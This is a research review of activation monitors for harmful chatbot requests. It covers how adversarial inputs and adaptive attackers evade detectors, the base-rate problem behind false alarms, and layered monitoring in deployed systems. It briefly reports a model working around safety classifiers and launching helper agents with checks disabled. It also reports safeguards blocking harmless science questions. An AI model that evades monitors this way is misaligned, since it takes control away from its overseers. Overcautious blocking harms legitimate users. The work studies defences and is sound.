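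Torralba and Efros recommended collecting data from several sources and borrowing negative examples from other collections. More sources appear to help probes. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, Wang and colleagues' probes recognised at most 42% of AdvBench and 29% of HarmBench, while Fomin's, trained on many sources, recognised 91% and 43%. The setups differ in other ways, and the AdvBench result may have benefited from a closely related dataset in the training data. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench together, accuracy on the pair fell from 71% to 45%.

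Engineering has therefore removed most of the failure on long prompts but much less of the failure on new sources. Even with David and Fomin's instruction, the average AUROC for Llama is 0.936, whereas tests on familiar sources routinely give more than 0.99. No technique tried so far replaces examples from the source where the monitor will be used.

Papers still vary in how well they test probes. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026), which deals with weapons-related requests, includes a test on harmless prompts full of biological terms, where a probe can't do well by reacting to vocabulary. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) randomly splits a large collection of jailbreaks into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. Wang and colleagues' probes had scored at least 98.8% on this kind of split.

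## Detecting inputs designed to fool a model

The probes in the cross-collection tests failed because different people had collected different requests. An opponent can cause such a failure deliberately by searching for the inputs that a model handles worst. Researchers faced this problem with images years before anyone built activation monitors for chatbots, and for a time they hoped that detectors based on a network's activations would solve it.

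### Small changes and wrong answers

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" for an image altered very slightly so that a network misclassifies it. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a network that correctly labels a picture of a panda but mislabels an altered copy that looks identical to a person. Random changes do much less harm. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues reported in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017) that random noise lowered one network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.6% to 79.2%, while adversarial changes of similar size lowered it to about 7% or less.

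Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the effect to the way networks add up their inputs. If a unit in the network multiplies an image x by weights w, then a change η alters the result by w·η:

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

Suppose every weight in a linear classifier is either 0.1 or −0.1, and each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, which range from 0 to 1, changes by 1/255. The weighted sum rises by about 1.2 if every change has the same sign as its weight, but typically moves by only about 0.02 if the signs are random, because most of the changes then cancel. In 2016, Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin disputed that this accumulation of small changes explains adversarial examples. They constructed images on which a linear classifier had no adversarial examples, and attributed the problem to class boundaries that run too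 close to the data.

The problem predates the term "adversarial examples". *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces it to work on spam filters in 2004, which showed that a few well-chosen changes to an email could fool a linear classifier and leave the message readable. Biggio and Roli complain that deep-learning researchers were "re-discovering well-known phenomena" and dating the field from 2014. They belonged to the older field and so had an interest in its priority, but the publication dates support them. While studying how to secure malware detectors, Biggio's own group found adversarial examples for neural networks at about the same time as *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013), which grew out of an attempt to understand what networks learn. This is another case of what Merton called multiples, in which researchers make the same discovery independently.

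### Detection as the easier task

By 2017, nobody had found a reliable way to make networks classify adversarial images correctly. Detecting them looked easier and would still be useful. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a face recognition system that has a person check an identity when it detects possible manipulation.

Metzen and colleagues attached a small neural network, in effect a nonlinear probe, to a middle layer of an image classifier. They made an adversarial copy of every training image, froze the classifier's weights, and trained the small network to tell copies from originals. On CIFAR-10, this detector was more than 80% accurate against every attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%, where guessing would score 50%. But detectors did not always transfer to other kinds of attack. On a ten-class subset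 of ImageNet, a detector trained on one attack was 89% accurate against that attack and 61% accurate against another.

Feinman and colleagues relied more on novelty detection. They assumed that adversarial images lie away from the region that natural images occupy, so that an image wrongly labelled "cat" should have activations unlike those of real cats. For an image x that the network assigns to class t, they computed

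K(x) = sum over training images xᵢ of class t of exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²)

Here φ(x) is the vector of activations in the last hidden layer, and σ sets how quickly a training image's contribution shrinks with distance. A low total suggests that the input was designed to fool the model. This method applies Bishop's 1994 density threshold to activations, although Feinman and colleagues cite no work on novelty detection.

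Density alone could miss an adversarial image close to the training images of the wrong class, so Feinman and colleagues added a measure of uncertainty. They ran each image through the network 50 times with different units switched off at random, and recorded how much the output varied. Each signal could detect images that the other missed. For one attack on CIFAR-10, uncertainty rose on only 4% of images, but density fell on 98.8%. A logistic regression combining the two had an AUROC of 0.926 on handwritten digits, 0.855 on CIFAR-10 and 0.902 on house numbers. Feinman and colleagues had criticised Metzen and colleagues' detector for learning from particular attacks, but they fitted their own logistic regression to examples of the same attacks they tested it on. Their regression had only two inputs, so it had less opportunity to overfit than Metzen and colleagues' detector.

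The attacks in these tests were not designed to evade the detector. Metzen and colleagues also tried one that was, and their detector's accuracy fell nearly to chance. A version trained to resist such attacks stayed above 70%. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) reports that many other published detectors failed when researchers who knew how the detectors worked tested them.

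### Testing by someone who knows the defence

Drawing on this history, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) says that anyone evaluating a defence should assume the opponent knows exactly how it works, and should try as hard as possible to defeat that particular defence. It calls an evaluation that doesn't attempt this "fundamentally flawed". The assumption that the opponent knows how the defence works comes from cryptography, where Auguste Kerckhoffs stated it in 1883. A defender may still keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system.

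Ordinary testing estimates how often a system fails on typical inputs, but an attacker needs only one input that works. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests would have about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker searching for one might find it quickly. Running a standard set of existing attacks isn't enough either, because those attacks were designed to beat other defences.

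Biggio and Roli describe a case where a weak test misled capable researchers. In 2013, Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported that their most aggressive evasion strategy got only 0.025% of malicious files past one detector of harmful PDFs. They suspected that the classifier's nonlinearity protected it, but their strategy was suited to linear classifiers. When they later used a strategy designed for nonlinear classifiers, those proved vulnerable too.

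Carlini and colleagues also require a defence to come with a threat model, which specifies what the opponent wants, knows and can do. Without one, nobody can tell what would refute the defence. In image research, the threat model usually limits how much the opponent can change the image, for example by letting each colour value move by at most 8/255. Carlini and colleagues admit that this limit is unrealistic, but think that a system that fails under it will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions too.

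### How a detector yields a classifier

Tramèr asked whether detection under such a limit is easier than classification. In his setting, a detector either classifies an image or rejects it. It is robust at distance ε on an image x if it classifies x correctly and either correctly classifies or rejects every altered image within ε of x. A detector that rejects everything is not robust, because it doesn't classify x. A classifier can't reject images, so to be robust it must correctly classify every altered image within ε of x.

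Tramèr's theorem is that any detector robust at distance ε can be turned into a classifier robust at distance ε/2, on at least the same share of images. Given a possibly altered image x̂, the classifier works like this:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it names a class, give that class as the answer.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and give the class it names for that image.
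3. If there is no such image, guess.

To see why this works, suppose that x̂ lies within ε/2 of an original x on which the detector is robust. If the detector accepts x̂, its answer is right by definition. If it rejects x̂, the search in step 2 must succeed, because x itself is within range and the detector accepts x. The search may find some other image x′ instead, but x′ can't be far from x:

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

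Within ε of x, the detector never names a wrong class. Since it accepted x′, the class it named must be right.

An invented one-dimensional example shows why the distance is halved. Suppose the original input is a cat at position 0, and the detector answers "cat" below 1, "dog" above 5, and rejects everything between. It is robust at distance 4 because everything from −4 to 4 is either labeled "cat" or rejected. The classifier searches within distance 2 of its input. If an opponent moves the cat to 2, the classifier searches from 0 to 4, finds accepted points only below 1, and correctly answers "cat". If the opponent moves it to 3.5, the classifier searches from 1.5 to 5.5, finds accepted points only above 5, and wrongly answers "dog".

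Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits every bit five times, the receiver can detect up to four errors, because it takes five to turn 00000 into 11111. But the receiver can correct only up to two, by choosing whichever valid message is closer to the one received.

The converse of the theorem also holds. A classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε, which rejects an image if the classifier gives a different answer for any image within ε/2 of it. This detector may reject some unaltered images that the classifier gets right. Apart from those rejections, the factor of two and the computing time, the two tasks are equally hard.

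The construction takes an enormous amount of computing time because Step 2 searches a region with thousands of dimensions for an image that a neural network will accept, and no efficient method is guaranteed to find one. The theorem therefore doesn't provide a practical classifier, but Tramèr uses it to check whether claims about detectors are plausible. The construction needs no additional training data, and the evidence he cites suggests that a shortage of data limits robust classifiers more than a shortage of computation does. If a detector's results imply a classifier far better than any that exists, either the detector is a breakthrough that its designers haven't recognized or the results are wrong.

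He applied this check to 14 published detectors, and the results of 12 implied classifiers much better than the best available in 2021. One of the 12 was the Mahalanobis detector, which Lee and colleagues had proposed for detecting both adversarial images and images from outside the training distribution. The table compares it with three detectors from 2019, by Miller and colleagues, Roth and colleagues, and Jha and colleagues. Of the 14, only the Roth and Jha detectors had results that did not imply a breakthrough in classification.

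| Detector | Images | Robust accuracy implied by its results, changes up to ε | Best classifier, changes up to ε/2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | At least 81% | 59% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | At least 75% | 30% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | At least 66% | 79% |
| Jha and colleagues | ImageNet | At least 30% | 55% |

For Feinman and colleagues' detector on CIFAR-10, the excess was small, at 43% against 36%. The most implausible claim was made for a 2021 detector tested on handwritten digits. The claim covered changes larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could have replaced one digit with another.

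The 14 detectors are not a random sample, because Tramèr chose ones whose results he could convert into robust accuracy, and a single AUROC was not enough for that. Most of the designers had tested only fixed attacks, but he treated their results as claims about the worst case, which some of them may not have intended. He also examined certified defences, whose accuracy is guaranteed by a mathematical proof. Their results closely matched the theorem's prediction, with 39% for a classifier at one distance and 37% for a detector at twice that distance.

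Later work has made modest progress. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, 2023) pointed out that earlier studies did not penalise a system for rejecting an altered image, even when the change was so slight that the system should have classified it. They set a larger penalty for rejecting images with smaller changes. On CIFAR-10, under attacks adapted to the defence, their method reduced the total loss by at least 7.3% compared with existing methods.

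### From altered images to rewritten requests

Tramèr's proof needs a limit on how far an opponent can move from the original input, but requests to a chatbot have no natural limit of this kind. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts them with images, where changing a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog is not an interesting attack, so the original image restricts what the opponent may do. A harmful answer from a chatbot is a failure whatever the request looked like, so the opponent can rewrite the request from scratch. Counting the letters changed is a poor way to set a limit, because replacing one word can make a harmless request harmful, while a complete rewording may leave its meaning intact.

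A monitor that sorts requests into harmful and harmless is already a classifier in Tramèr's sense. An image detector succeeds if it rejects an altered picture of a cat, even if nothing identifies the cat. A harm monitor's alarm is one of its two classes, so it has no separate, easier detection task. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that activation monitors must fail. This is little reassurance, because attackers have more freedom against monitors than against image classifiers, and Rando and colleagues describe even the problem of small changes to images as "largely unsolved".

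A chatbot's operator can limit or ban accounts, an advantage this theory leaves out. An opponent in Tramèr's setting can prepare the perfect input in private, but someone who has to experiment on the live service risks an alarm with every attempt. If a monitor had an independent 80% chance of catching each attempt, the chance of making ten without an alarm would be about one in ten million. But real attempts by one person aren't independent, and a banned user may open another account. The advantage disappears if the opponent can run the model privately, as with models whose weights anyone can download.

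The rule about informed opponents applies unchanged to monitors, and recent papers follow it to different degrees. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) considers opponents who know the monitoring algorithm but not its secret key, much as Kerckhoffs recommended. For *Constitutional Classifiers++*, people spent over 1,700 hours trying to defeat systems Anthropic had built. Nobody found a single method that made the final system answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. But the paper compared probes with other classifiers on a fixed set of jailbreaks. Kramár and colleagues call their test on attacks disguised as stories "adaptive red teaming", although a language model wrote each final prompt in a single attempt, without feedback from the probe. They write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of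 adaptive attacks.

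## False alarms when real attacks are rare

Almost everyone who uses a chatbot wants something harmless, so a monitor that rarely flags harmless requests may still raise many more false alarms than true ones, even when nobody is trying to fool it. Security researchers met this problem decades ago with software that searched a computer's logs for signs of a break-in.

Much of that software followed a design that Dorothy Denning published in 1987 as *An Intrusion-Detection Model*. She assumed that anyone exploiting a system's weaknesses would have to use the system abnormally. A thief with a stolen password might log in at a strange hour, for example, and browse through directories that the account's owner never opened. Her design kept a statistical profile of each user and compared every new log entry, or audit record, with it. In one version, an alarm goes off when a measurement x lies more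 than d standard deviations σ from its average μ:

|x − μ| > dσ

Chebyshev's inequality limits the share of normal values that cross this line to 1/d², whatever the distribution of x. For d = 4, the limit is 6.25%. Another version used correlations between several measurements, as Hotelling's control chart had done.

### A perfect detector with too many alarms

A false positive rate of 6.25% would be far too high in practice, and so would much lower rates. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small office with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. The office produces about a million audit records a day, and two intrusion attempts a day affect about ten records each. So 20 records in a million come from intrusions, a base rate of 0.00002.

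Now give the office a detector that flags all 20 of these records and wrongly flags only one harmless record in 100,000. There are 999,980 harmless records, so it raises about 10 false alarms. Of its 30 alarms, 20 are right, or two thirds. If π is the base rate, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate, the general formula is Bayes' theorem:

share of alarms that are right = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

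| True positive rate | False positive rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 20 | 10 | 67% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 14 | 10 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 100 | 17% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |

Missing almost a third of the intrusions barely changes the last column, but a tenfold rise in the false positive rate makes it much worse. Axelsson concluded that false alarms are the limiting factor for such a system. For half the alarms to be right, the false positive rate can't be higher than the base rate, even if the detector catches every intrusion.

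People tend to overlook how rare an event is when judging whether an alarm is real, a mistake called the "base-rate fallacy". Axelsson illustrates it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

The imaginary office has one security officer, who probably has other duties. Axelsson believed that the officer would soon learn to ignore the alarms if about half were false, even if there were few enough to investigate them all. He noted that people in the security business have long known that the best time to get past an ordinary electronic alarm is during the day, when staff are used to false alarms.

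Axelsson called his probabilities subjective. He based the traffic figures on a 1998 evaluation. Some systems in that evaluation seemed to achieve low false positive rates, but he doubted that those rates would hold elsewhere, because the developers had received training data very similar to the test data. The same doubt applies to any probe whose builders test it on held-out examples from the datasets used to train it. Axelsson also expected the false alarm problem to get worse, since faster computers would produce more records without attracting proportionally more intruders.

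### The same sum for a chatbot

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day, and 1,000 of them, or one in 10,000, are real attempts to get help with an attack. These figures and the monitors in the last three rows of the table are invented.

| True positive rate | False positive rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
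| 43% | 1% | 430 | 99,990 | 0.4% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 800 | 9,999 | 7% |
| 80% | 0.01% | 800 | 1,000 | 44% |
| 80% | 0.001% | 800 | 100 | 89% |

The top row shows the rates for the best probe McKenzie and colleagues built to recognise high-stakes conversations. At the same threshold in their own tests, about 98% of its alarms would have been correct, because they balanced every test set so that half of the conversations were high-stakes. They also removed conversations that GPT-4o, which supplied the labels, found ambiguous or could not rate with confidence, though live traffic contains many such conversations.

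The top row somewhat understates the probe's usefulness. A conversation can be high-stakes because somebody needs medical advice, and such conversations are much more common than attacks. If one conversation in ten were high-stakes, 83% of the alarms would be right. The probe could therefore be useful for finding conversations that deserve extra care but useless for finding attackers.

McKenzie and colleagues similarly concluded from the low detection rate that neither the probes nor most of the language models they tested could work alone where a false positive directly affects a user. They recommend using the probe as an initial filter, where a false positive rate of 20% to 40% may be acceptable and the detection rate is much higher.

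### Why so few networks used anomaly detectors

By 2010, researchers had published many anomaly detectors for network traffic, but hardly anyone used them. Most deployed systems looked for signatures of known attacks instead. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why, given that machine learning was working well for recommending products, reading printed text and filtering spam.

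Sommer and Paxson answered that those successes involved a different kind of problem. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and legitimate mail, while an anomaly detector learns from normal traffic and then has to recognise something it has never seen. They argued that machine learning is much better at finding activity similar to what it has already seen, so it suits variants of known attacks better than new ones. Researchers had mostly promoted anomaly detection as a way to find new attacks.

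Sommer and Paxson named five difficulties. Errors have serious consequences, because every false alarm takes up an analyst's time and one missed attack can do serious damage, whereas a shop that recommends the wrong book loses almost nothing. Training data are scarce. Even harmless traffic varies so much that a stable definition of "normal" is hard to find. There is a "semantic gap" between reporting that something is unusual and telling the operator what it means. Detectors are also hard to evaluate, because network owners can't easily share real traffic and the standard public data sets were old and simulated. Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to choose a narrow target, work out how much harm errors would do, and find out why a detector flags what it flags.

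Later security research suggests that these problems persisted. In 2022, Daniel Arp and colleagues checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common pitfalls in using machine learning, including ignoring the base rate. Every paper had at least three. In a study Bushra Alahmadi and colleagues published the same year, analysts in security operations centres attributed most of their false alarms to "benign triggers", where the detector correctly matched the pattern it was built to detect, but the activity was legitimate in that organisation. Better pattern recognition won't remove these alarms, because the detector lacks information about who is acting and why.

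Sommer and Paxson's criticism applies only partly to a probe for harmful requests. Its builders train it on both harmful and harmless examples, as with a spam filter, and can use language models to generate as many as they want. The semantic gap is also smaller than for a distance score, which measures how unusual a request is rather than how harmful. But the probe is then subject to their point that classifiers are better at finding variants of known attacks than new ones, which is consistent with how much worse probes perform on requests from a new source.

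Harmless activity triggers false alarms in chatbot monitoring in almost the same way, since an attacker and a professional security tester may send the same request word for word. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, the probe they selected for detecting cyberattacks flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but 6.7% of harmless prompts about security. Gemini 2.5 Flash, when asked directly, flagged 0.3% of the ordinary prompts and 14.1% of the security ones.

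Because attacks are rare, Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks. These weights apply to error rates, so the relative weight of a single error depends on how common attacks are. If one conversation in 10,000 were an attack, one missed attack would count as much as about 1,000 false alarms. The researchers gave false alarms on harmless security questions less than half the weight of missed attacks, because they considered it acceptable to flag such questions occasionally. That choice is reasonable for the average user but less attractive for people who work in security.

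In *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025) draw six lessons for AI safety from cybersecurity. The lessons cover subjects such as memory corruption and undiscovered software flaws, but none concerns intrusion detection or false alarms.

### Ten chances to be wrong

A false positive rate means little until someone says what it is a rate of. If a monitor wrongly flags a share p of harmless attempts at a task, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n attempts is

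1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If false alarms are independent and each attempt has a p = 5% chance of raising one, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, in ten attempts and 64% in 20. To keep that chance at 5% for a set of ten, the monitor would have to raise a false alarm on only about 0.5% of single attempts.

In practice, errors are seldom independent. The rate for ten attempts stays at 5% if the monitor always errs on the same tasks, and reaches 50% if its errors never coincide. Gao points out that more data on single attempts can't show which case is closer to the truth. Someone has to measure the rate for the unit that matters, such as a user's whole task.

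Gao did this for an agent built on a small Qwen model, with ten attempts at each task. To set the thresholds, he took the highest score among the safe attempts in each of 100 calibration cases that he had kept aside. At the 5% threshold, the monitor that missed all 38 unsafe cases despite its AUROC of 0.92 also raised no false alarms, so it flagged nothing. Two other monitors, with thresholds set to allow false alarms in 10% of cases, raised them in 18.7% and 20%. Gao calculates that if the test cases resembled the calibration cases, the probability of a rate as high as 18.7% would be about 0.2%, so the two sets probably differed.

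Establishing a low false positive rate also takes a lot of data. If the builder sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent harmless cases, the chance that the true false positive rate is above α is at most (1 − α)ᵐ. For 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 5%, m has to be at least 59. Gao had only 23 harmless cases in an experiment with a web-browsing agent, and set no threshold there. By the same formula, a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless cases, and Axelsson's one in 100,000 takes about 300,000. The cases also have to come from the kind of traffic that the monitor will receive.

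Gao does not conclude from this that activation monitors don't work. On McKenzie and colleagues' data, a monitor that used only the words of a conversation had an AUROC of 0.940, and adding activations raised it to only 0.957. But at the threshold for 5% false alarms, the same addition raised detection from 38% to 64%. AUROC can therefore obscure improvements as well as failures. The result on the 38 cases comes from one small model and one kind of attack, and Gao chose to group attempts in tens. An agent that makes a single attempt would need to be tested separately.

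### Asking for a second opinion

The usual remedy is to let the first alarm do nothing except call in a more accurate and more expensive detector. A false alarm at the first stage then costs some computation and doesn't bother a user, so the builder can set a low threshold. *Agentic Security* (2026), which covers language-model tools for testing the security of networks, gives the arithmetic in terms of odds. The odds that an alarm is right are the odds of an attack beforehand, multiplied by the ratio of the detector's true positive rate to its false positive rate. If two detectors err independently, their ratios multiply:

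odds = π/(1 − π) × TPR₁/FPR₁ × TPR₂/FPR₂

Suppose again that 1,000 of 10 million conversations are attacks. The first stage catches 90% of attacks and flags 5% of harmless conversations, and the second catches 90% of the attacks that reach it and flags 1% of the harmless conversations. If the second detector worked alone on all the traffic, it would raise 900 true alarms and about 100,000 false ones. Behind the first stage, it raises 810 true alarms and about 5,000 false ones. The share of alarms that are true rises from 0.9% to 14%, and the expensive second detector processes only about half a million conversations, a twentieth of the total. However, the two stages together miss 90 more attacks than the second detector would alone.

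The gain depends heavily on how independent the two stages' errors are. Suppose the second stage repeats the first stage's verdict in a fraction ρ of the conversations it receives and judges the rest independently.

| ρ | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 810 | 5,000 | 14% |
| 1% | 811 | 9,950 | 7.5% |
| 10% | 819 | 54,500 | 1.5% |
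| 50% | 855 | 252,500 | 0.3% |
| 100% | 900 | 500,000 | 0.2% |

False alarms double if the second detector simply repeats the first one's verdict in one conversation out of a hundred. A small overlap in errors does more harm when the second detector is better by itself. *Agentic Security* warns that a scorer and a judge from the same model family tend to fail on the same inputs, and describes two prompts to one model as "one detector with extra latency".

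A probe and a separate language model should be less alike, since one reads activations and the other reads text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives some evidence for this. On about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get dangerous information out of a model, the scores of a probe and an external classifier were less strongly correlated than those of two external classifiers. Averaging the probe's scores with a classifier's also stopped more attacks than averaging the two classifiers' scores. But the exchanges were all attempted attacks, so the correlation mainly reflects which attacks the detectors miss. The number of false alarms depends on whether they make the same mistakes about harmless conversations, and measuring that would require ordinary traffic.

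Which conversations get a second check also matters. The final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* rechecks every conversation that the probe scores above a threshold. Kramár and colleagues use the language model only when the probe is uncertain, so a harmless request with a very high score is not rechecked.

McKenzie and colleagues send the conversations whose probe scores are closest to the median to a more expensive model. In a balanced test set, the median lies near the border between the two classes, where the probe is least certain. If only one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, the median conversation is an ordinary one, and this rule would use the expensive model on cases that are already clear. They tried other rules, including one based on the highest and lowest scores, and found the median rule the most consistent. A test on realistic traffic might well have reversed that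 ranking.

### Monitors in use

Anthropic ran its two-stage system as a shadow deployment on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99 of every 100 exchanges it received. An earlier Anthropic system had refused 0.38%. Anthropic said in its announcement that the new system adds about 1% more computation.

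The 0.05% figure counts everything the system flagged, including any real attacks. At that rate, 10 million conversations would produce 5,000 refusals. If 1,000 of those conversations were attacks and the system caught every one, four refusals in five would still be mistakes. This result is tolerable if a mistake means one unhelpful answer, but poor if it means a suspended account.

The lower cost did not obviously weaken the defence. Attackers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, compared with five in 569,000 on an earlier two-stage version without probes. These are too few vulnerabilities to show that either system is better.

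Anthropic has since used more cautious settings for more capable models. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it warned that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, and reported that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. When they trigger, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The 5% figure isn't directly comparable with 0.05% of queries, because a session can contain many queries. But at 0.05% per query, with independent errors, a session would need about a hundred queries to have a 5% chance of an alarm. If the real figure was close to 5%, the more cautious settings probably account for part of the difference.

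False alarms can also be much more common on particular subjects than the average suggests. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the safeguards interfered with independent tests of the model. Its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. Working scientists may therefore have triggered the safeguards far more often than the average user did. *Constitutional Classifiers++* had similarly reported that its probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did.

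Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports fewer false positives for the next version, Fable 5.1, than for Fable 5 at launch. It adds that the classifiers keep a wider safety margin because the model is better at cyberattacks, and that they will still block some harmless uses. It also gives something close to a measured base rate for misbehaviour by the model itself. Anthropic's internal monitoring caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or starting helper agents with the checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. If the rate were exactly 0.01%, and a monitor caught every case but wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest, about one in eleven of its alarms would be correct. The true rate could be higher, since the count includes only what the monitoring found.

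OpenAI has used activation classifiers to detect cyber abuse since GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published shortly before the release of a more capable model, warns that its safeguards may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. The document gives no false positive rate. Repeated checks would produce the most false alarms on long tasks, although OpenAI doesn't say this is why those tasks may be affected.

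OpenAI also runs a separate monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions to detect unauthorised actions. When this monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, it may ask the user to review the action before the model continues, which makes the user the second stage. The user's errors should be quite different from a classifier's, at least until the user gets used to false alarms, as Axelsson's security officer would, and starts approving everything.

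OpenAI also applies stricter measures to accounts it assesses as higher risk, where the base rate of attacks should be higher. The model refuses a broader range of cyber requests from these accounts, and the monitoring uses more context. If one in 100 conversations from these accounts were an attack, a monitor that caught 80% of attacks and flagged 0.1% of harmless conversations would be right in 89% of its alarms, compared with 7% if one in 10,000 were an attack. This improvement depends on choosing the right accounts, and OpenAI's method of choosing them is also a detector with false positives.

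## How well the newer papers cite the older ones

Security researchers still cite Axelsson's calculation. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) cites both it and Sommer and Paxson's critique as reasons to replace older anomaly detectors with systems that look up relevant documents and reason about them. New security researchers are likely to come across both papers early on, but someone who builds probes for a chatbot may never see them, because security and alignment researchers mostly publish in different places and use different terms.

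Alignment researchers disagree about how much relevant work they miss in this way. They mostly argue about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Many of the methods used in activation monitors come from that field.

### The charge and the replies

Some of the harshest critics work on AI safety themselves. In 2023, they complained that safety researchers working on interpretability had repeated or renamed several lines of existing work. They also reported that people in the field often told newcomers to start a project rather than spend much time reading the literature.

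One of the critics' examples was contrast-consistent search, the method Burns and colleagues used to look for truth without labels. Burns and colleagues call their classifier a probe but do not discuss the existing research on probes. The critics thought "contrastive probing" would have been a clearer name. They also objected to "unsupervised", because the method needs pairs of opposite statements, and learning from such pairs is usually called "self-supervised". The complaints about names are minor, but the complaint about missing references is fair, since the older studies contained checks that would have strengthened the paper.

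The critics also described detecting deception and detecting trojans as almost the same technical problem. In both cases, a model behaves well until some condition is met, then behaves differently. The main difference is that somebody plants a trojan, usually by poisoning the training data, while deception would arise from training that went wrong in another way. The critics did not call this a major blind spot, since many safety researchers already saw the connection and were doing good work on trojans.

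The critics' longest example was about vocabulary. Safety researchers use "polysemanticity" for a single unit of a network that responds to several unrelated things, and "superposition" for the way a network can represent more concepts than it has units. Other machine learning researchers had studied much the same problem since 2012, calling it "entanglement", and a 2016 paper on word vectors had already used both "polysemous" and "superposition". According to the critics, the two groups were working on one problem under different names. They acknowledged that a 2022 safety paper had discussed the older work much more thoroughly than earlier ones.

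Several people replied to the critics. One thought that reframing and even reinventing existing work had value, and that the critics had not considered the case for it fairly. Another objected to calling looser resemblances "reinventing". For instance, the critics had argued that working out which algorithm a network implements is much like program synthesis, in which software writes a program to fit a specification. This similarity may be a good reason to read about program synthesis, but it does not show that anybody had reinvented it.

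A third reply was that trojan detectors rely on a sharp change in behaviour when the trigger appears, and deception need not cause one. Whether an answer is deceptive depends on the reasoning behind it and on the standards people apply to that reasoning, so a model could deceive its users while behaving much as an honest model would.

This reply seems right about the goal, but the critics are right about most of the experiments so far. The sleeper agents and the models with Alice and Bob quirks all had a cue in the prompt that switched the behaviour, which effectively makes them trojans. One can judge a reframing by whether it led anyone to try something that the old description gave little reason to try. Christiano's did, because he asked for the reasons behind an output, and this led EleutherAI's researchers to build detectors from features meant to capture what had caused an answer. These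 detectors did worse overall than ones built from plain activations, but the result was still useful.

### Two communities studying the same models

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes the division in interpretability as a historical accident. Language researchers had been publishing analyses of what neural networks learn about grammar since 2016. They started the BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) added an interpretability track to its main conference in 2020.

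That same year, Chris Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in a series of posts by OpenAI researchers about image networks. He wanted to distinguish his approach from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered most to a network's answer and made up most interpretability work on images at the time. His approach was new in image research. In 2021 some of these researchers, who had moved to Anthropic, turned to language models. Saphra and Wiegreffe consider the goals and methods of that work "a direct continuation of the existing field".

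Many who joined the newer group came from outside language processing, or from outside machine learning, because they thought that understanding language models might reduce an existential risk. Until the middle of 2023 they mostly shared their results on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed academic publication because they thought it would speed up dangerous AI capabilities. Many language researchers therefore did not know the newer community existed, and the newer community may have assumed that language researchers were absent from the forums because they were not interested.

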